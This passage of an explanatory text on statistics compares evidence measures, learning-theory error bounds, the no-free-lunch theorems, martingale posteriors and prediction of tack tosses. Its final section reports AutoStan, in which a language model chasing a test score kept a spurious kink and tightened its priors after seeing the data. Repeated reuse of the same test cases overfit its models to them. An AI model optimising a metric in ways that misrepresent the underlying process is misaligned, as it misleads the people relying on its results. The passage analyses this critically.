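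They call the evidence for no signal decisive because its strength was at least 0.996. But the second run gave a ratio of 1.24 to 1.34, so it raised the probability of no signal by about a third at most. The strength was high because zero was almost the best-fitting value, and the best-fitting value always has a strength of 1, however few data there are. For example, if a coin is tossed once and lands heads, then under a uniform prior the hypothesis that it always lands heads has a ratio of 2 and a strength of 1. The strength measure therefore works much better for evidence against a value than for evidence in its favour, where the width of the plausible region is a better guide.

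## How does this differ from learning to predict?

Relative belief ratios, Bayes factors and p-values all concern claims about how the data arose. Many people who collect data have no such claim to test. A bank wants to know which borrowers will repay, and an email provider which messages are spam. Either would use a rule nobody could interpret, as long as it kept predicting well. *Statistical learning theory*, which began in Russia in the 1960s, studies when a rule that worked on old cases will also work on new ones.

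### A bound on future error

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the standard setting. Each case has an input, such as the text of an email, and a label, such as "spam". A *predictor* is a rule that gives a label to every possible input. The analyst chooses a class of predictors and a loss, which is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The cases are independent draws from a single unknown probability distribution, which can be any distribution.

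A predictor's *training error*, $\hat R(f)$, is the share of the observed cases it gets wrong. Its *true error*, $R(f)$, is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. The analyst can calculate the training error but wants to know the true error.

For one predictor, chosen before anyone sees the data, this is like estimating a coin's chance of heads from $n$ tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large gap:

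$$P\left(|\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the two errors therefore differ by less than 0.014 with a probability of at least 95%.

But analysts choose their predictor after seeing the data, usually by taking the one with the lowest training error. This can go badly wrong. A predictor that memorises the labels of the training emails and answers "spam" to everything else has a training error of zero, yet it has learned nothing about new emails. The analyst needs a limit that holds for every predictor in the class at once. If there are $m$ of them, the chance that at least one has a large gap is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

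$$P\left(\text{some } f \text{ has } |\hat R(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$, with 1,000 predictors and 10,000 cases, gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\log 40{,}000}{20{,}000}} = 0.023.$$

So with 95% confidence, training and true error differ by at most 2.3 percentage points for all 1,000 predictors. If the analyst picks one with a training error of 10%, its true error is between 7.7% and 12.3%. If it has the lowest training error in the class, its true error is at most 4.6 points higher than the best predictor's, because its own training error could be 2.3 points too low and the best predictor's 2.3 points too high. The margin grows slowly with the size of the class, and would be 3.0 points for a million predictors.

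Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite classes by counting the different ways in which a class can label a sample. In the toxicity experiment, there are infinitely many rules of the form "the animal dies if its dose is above a certain level", but they label the four doses in only five different ways. The best rule predicts death at the two higher doses and is wrong about 3 of the 20 animals, a training error of 15%. With five rules and 20 cases the margin is 0.36, so even if future animals receive the same four doses equally often, the bound allows a true error of up to 51%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

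### What the bound needs

The bound doesn't require a true model, so none of the 1,000 predictors has to be right, or even good. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf contrast this with standard statistics, which usually assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family. The bound also doesn't require a prior or meaningful parameters. Two spam filters that label every email the same way have the same error, even if their parameters have nothing in common.

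It does require independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of a search for new drugs, in which chemists have tested only a few compounds, chosen for a reason. These are not a random sample of the untested compounds, so a low training error gives little assurance that predictions for the untested ones will be accurate. Spam filters have a similar problem, because spammers change their methods to evade the filters.

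Learning to predict requires a loss function, because the loss function defines what counts as a good prediction. Evans excludes it because data cannot contradict it. The 95% is an ordinary frequentist confidence level that holds whatever the unknown distribution is.

The bound covers the worst case, so it can be far too pessimistic. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that bounds of this kind may be valid but loose for models that fit their training data perfectly, as many neural networks do. People who build such models mostly rely on a simpler check, the error on cases they have set aside. Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor applies to that check, provided they use the set-aside cases only once.

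### When the false model predicts better

Suppose an outcome follows the equation

$$y = 0.2x + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1 and the predictor $x$ is standardised, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst with 20 cases can either estimate the effect of $x$ or leave $x$ out. The model that leaves it out is false.

For a new case, the noise adds 1 to the expected squared error under both models. Leaving out $x$ adds the square of the missing effect, $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Estimating the effect adds the variance of the estimate, which is about $1/20 = 0.05$. So the false model, which leaves out $x$, predicts better until the analyst has about 25 cases. Riha and colleagues found the same in simulations with weak predictors.

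An analyst who only wants to predict $y$ should prefer the model without $x$, but that doesn't show that $x$ has no effect. If $x$ were the dose of a cheap drug, an effect of 0.2 might be well worth having, and an analyst who only compared predictions would miss it.

A third option is to estimate the effect and then halve the estimate. This adds a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0125, for a total of 0.0225, which is less than either model adds. Halving works here because the true effect is small. If the effect were 1, halving would add about 0.26, five times as much as ordinary estimation. To decide whether to halve, the analyst needs some idea of how large the effect is likely to be, and a prior is a way to state that idea.

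### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known argument over these aims began in 2001 with *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, by the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes. He thought nearly all statisticians belonged to a culture that assumes a model for the inside of the box, such as the logistic curve, and draws conclusions about nature from the model's coefficients. The other culture treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well on new cases.

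As Helland and colleagues summarise it, Breiman blamed the first culture's near-exclusive use of such models for irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions, and for keeping statisticians away from interesting problems. He wanted a more varied set of tools that still included models.

One of his best arguments was that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. With 30 possible predictors, there are 142,506 ways to choose five for a regression. Many of these sets usually fit almost as well as the best one, and each gives a different account of which predictors matter. A statistician who reports only the best-fitting set presents its account as though the data had ruled out the others.

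Breiman went further and claimed that models that predict more accurately give more reliable information about the process that generated the data. This is plausible when one method predicts far better than another, as in the cases he had in mind. The model without $x$ shows that it isn't true in general.

David Cox replied in the same issue that scientists often need predictions about conditions unlike those in their data. He asked, for example, how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. An algorithm may accurately predict which patients get cancer under current practice and still get this answer wrong, because patients who have many X-rays are often already ill. Bradley Efron, another commenter, pointed out that the post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, whereas medical researchers usually want to learn something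 about the disease.

Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), treated the dispute as one about purposes rather than cultures. Someone testing a causal explanation tries to avoid bias, because bias misrepresents the cause, while someone predicting cares only about the sum of squared bias and variance and can accept more of one in return for less of the other. According to Shmueli, a regression that wrongly omits a predictor tends to predict better than one that includes it when the data are noisy, the true effect is small, the sample is small, and the predictors are closely correlated.

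Efron argues in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020) that prediction is the easiest of the three tasks in the title. Suppose 25 measurements come from a bell curve. The expected squared error of their median is over 50% larger than that of their average when estimating the true mean, but only about 2% larger when predicting a 26th measurement, because most of the error in either prediction comes from noise in the new measurement. A predictive score can therefore barely distinguish a good estimate from a mediocre one.

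Identifying the predictors that matter, called attribution, is harder still. Efron applied Breiman's random forest algorithm to gene activity in 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer, and it predicted very well which men had the disease. When he removed the genes it had relied on, a new forest did almost as well without them, so the first forest's choice of genes had revealed little about the disease. The accuracy also depended on dividing the men at random into training and test groups. It fell sharply when Efron trained the forest on the men listed first and tested it on those listed last.

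### Does learning need prior assumptions too?

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to show that no method of prediction is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error rate of one half.

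Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the model that does best in cross-validation is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

The weak point is the assumption that all histories are equally probable. For a coin, it means that every sequence of heads and tails has the same probability, so after 19 heads in a row the chance of another is still one half. Someone with a uniform prior on the chance of heads would put it at 20/21. The first assumption amounts to certainty that the past has no bearing on the future, so nobody can learn in such a world, though both assumptions sound like ignorance. Wolpert replied that anyone who believes in a different distribution must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify his own too, as well as the supposition that any distribution governs which situations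 learners face.

A weaker result survives without that assumption. For every method that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but deny that it undermines the methods people use, because most of those methods take a second input as well, a model or a class of predictors. Choosing the predictor with the lowest training error is one such method. Whatever the distribution, its expected true error is within

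$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{2n}}$$

of the best in the class, which is 0.019 for 1,000 predictors and 10,000 cases. Choosing the predictor with the highest training error brings the analyst equally close to the worst. So there is a good reason to prefer the first method, given the class. Bayesian conditioning has a similar justification, given the model and the prior.

Wolpert has continued to defend the theorems, arguing in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that scientists' preference for cross-validation must correspond to a bias towards a particular prior over the possible truths. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede something close to this. They accept that the preference for low training error depends on assuming that data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that justifying this assumption leads back to the problem of induction.

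Learning theory therefore needs assumptions, but they needn't take the form of a prior. The class of predictors also meets one of Evans's requirements rather well, because data can contradict the claim that it contains a good predictor. If the best of the 1,000 predictors has a training error of 45%, the bound implies with 95% confidence that all of them have a true error of at least 42.7%, and the analyst should look for another class. It is much harder to check that future cases will resemble past ones, because old data can show that a distribution has already drifted but not that it is about to drift.

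### Only observables are real

Some Bayesians also put prediction first, while still assigning probabilities to what they want to know. Bruno de Finetti, whose betting argument supports coherence, thought people should assign probabilities only to things they could observe, and he regarded parameters as "metaphysical". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid names de Finetti as a big influence and calls prediction a special case of concentrating on observables.

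The American statistician Seymour Geisser, one of the two inventors of cross-validation, held a similar view. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2008), he called parameters "artifacts of our minds". He considered them real only as the value that a statistic approaches as the number of observations grows without limit. A coin's chance of heads would then be the share of heads in an endless series of tosses. Geisser liked predictions because the person who makes one finds out whether it was right.

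De Finetti proved that starting from observables loses little. Suppose someone considers all orderings of the same heads and tails equally probable, however long the series. Their predictions must then match those of someone who believes in a fixed chance of heads and has a prior for it. For example, Pólya's urn behaves like a coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads.

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this idea into a method. They attribute uncertainty about a parameter to missing observations, because anyone who had seen the whole endless series would know the parameter exactly. The analyst supplies a rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones, and a computer fills in the rest:

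1. Draw an imaginary observation from the current prediction.
2. Add it to the data and update the prediction.
3. Continue until the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads, has settled down, and record its value.
4. Return to the real data and repeat the process many times.

The recorded values form the *martingale posterior*. For example, after four heads in five tosses, a uniform prior gives a chance of 5/7 that the next toss is heads. This rises to 6/8 after an imaginary head and falls to 5/8 after an imaginary tail. The average of the two, weighted by how probable each is, equals the current prediction:

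$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times \tfrac{6}{8} + \tfrac{2}{7} \times \tfrac{5}{8} = \tfrac{5}{7}.$$

A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. On average, the imaginary tosses don't push the prediction in either direction. With this rule, the recorded shares of heads have the same distribution as the ordinary posterior. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under fairly general conditions, the two distributions agree whenever the predictions come from a model and a prior.

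Fong and colleagues also allow prediction rules that don't come from a model and a prior. The simplest predicts that the next observation will be a random pick from those already seen, which gives a method called the Bayesian bootstrap. After four heads in five tosses, the predicted chance of heads is 4/5. But after five heads in five tosses, the rule predicts heads forever, so every imaginary series ends with 100% heads. The martingale posterior then gives probability 1 to the coin never landing tails, which no sensible prior would do after five tosses.

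Fong and colleagues design smoother rules for continuous measurements, where the simple rule gives no probability to values not yet observed. They admit that choosing a rule is subjective, but they think it is no more subjective than choosing a likelihood. They also give up the usual coherence of Bayesian updating and require only that the predictions converge and stay unbiased. Other statisticians have adopted the approach, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) uses it to sort data into groups.

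This is an attractive way to avoid priors on parameters that nobody understands. The quantity of interest can be anything the analyst could calculate from a complete population, such as a median, so it has a clear meaning even if no model is true. But the Bayesian bootstrap makes no prediction before the first observation and so implies no prior. Without a prior, an analyst cannot calculate the relative belief ratio, which Evans uses to decide whether the data count for or against a particular value.

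### Twenty more tosses of a tack

Evans regards prediction as one more task for the relative belief ratio, and Al-Labadi and colleagues argue for this with the tack that landed point up six times in 20 tosses. The aim is to predict the next 20 tosses in order. With a uniform prior on the chance of landing point up, the probability of a particular sequence with $k$ point-up landings is

$$\frac{21\binom{20}{6}}{41\binom{40}{6+k}}.$$

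This is highest when $k = 0$, so the most probable sequence is all point down. Al-Labadi and colleagues call this prediction absurd and prefer the relative belief prediction, which is any of the 38,760 sequences with exactly six point-up landings.

Whether the all-down prediction is absurd depends on what it is for. The next table compares it with any one sequence that relative belief favors.

| Predicted sequence | Chance that all 20 are right | Expected number right | Relative belief ratio |
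|---|---|---|---|
| All point down | 0.5% | 13.6 | 0.11 |
| A particular sequence with six point up | 0.0004% | 11.5 | 2.9 |

Someone who wins a prize for getting the whole sequence right should predict that every toss will land point down, which is about 1,500 times as likely to win. Someone who gets a dollar for each correct toss should predict the same, because each toss has only a 7/22 chance of landing point up and nobody knows which ones will. A learning theorist would recommend this prediction without assuming that the tack will never land point up.

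People use the most probable sequence when they need the whole sequence to be right. For example, engineers often decode noisy radio signals by searching for the most probable message, using methods such as the Viterbi algorithm. In other tasks, the most probable sequence can be useless. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found in 2019 that a translation program gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences they tested. The most probable sequence is a poor description of what a typical sequence looks like, but people can defend using it without claiming that it is typical.

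To describe a typical result, it makes more sense to predict the number of point-up landings, on which the posterior and relative belief agree. Al-Labadi and colleagues still consider it a substantial failing that the posterior gives a reasonable answer only when the problem is changed. It seems fairer to call these different problems. The relative belief ratio answers a question about evidence by identifying the sequences whose probability the data raised most, but it predicts the tosses less accurately than the method it is meant to replace.

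### A language model that chases a score

In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) hands the choice of a Bayesian model to a language model and judges the result by its predictions. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes a statistical model in the programming language Stan, and a script fits it to training data. The script then calculates the average

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid \text{training data})$$

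over $N$ test cases that the language model never sees. Lower scores are better. The language model keeps or reverses each change and tries another, until three in a row have failed or it has tried 20 models. Its instructions call the score the only metric, though it also sees warnings about whether the computation worked properly.

The results partly support Breiman's claim that accurate predictions reveal how the data were generated. In one test, the data followed a wavy curve with uneven noise, and about 6% of the 500 training cases were extreme outliers. The first model, a straight line, scored 2.16 (lower is better). After 11 changes the score was 1.23, slightly better than the 1.25 of a leading black-box method. The true distribution would have scored 1.14. The language model had also found the right wave and a separate process that produced the outliers, whose share it estimated at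 about 6%. As Dürr points out, anyone can read these assumptions in the code, which is not possible with the black box.

Another test was less reassuring. Dürr generated data from 15 groups, each with its own straight line. In its tenth change, the language model added a kink to every line at $x = 0$. The true lines had no kink, but the score improved from 1.284 to 1.274, so the kink stayed. With 75 test cases, that improvement means the kinked model made the test data about twice as probable as the previous model did, which is weaker evidence than four heads in five tosses gave for the trick coin. In a third test, the final model scored slightly better than the true distribution, which can happen only by luck. Dürr attributes both results to repeated use of the same test cases, which gradually fits the model to them.

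Fresh test cases would expose this kind of overfitting, but several of Evans's requirements concern things that no predictive score measures, such as where the prior came from. In the third test, the language model improved the score by tightening its priors after looking at the training data. Such a prior may predict well, but it doesn't represent what anybody knew beforehand. Dürr accepts this when prediction is the goal, but advises people who want to draw inferences to put in their real prior beliefs before a final run. That would fix the prior, but the test cases would still have influenced the choice of model.

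The score also measures the model and prior together, so a bad score doesn't show which of them is wrong. Evans and Moshonov's checks might, because they test the two separately. The score can be good even when the prior conflicts with the data, because with enough training data a badly misplaced prior barely affects the predictions.

The score from a single run also doesn't measure bias. Before trusting the kink, a scientist would want to know how often this search would add one to lines that are really straight. Dürr could estimate that by running the whole procedure on many simulated data sets. The language model also kept the kink because of an improvement of 0.010, although neither the score nor anyone involved had set how large a kink must be to matter.
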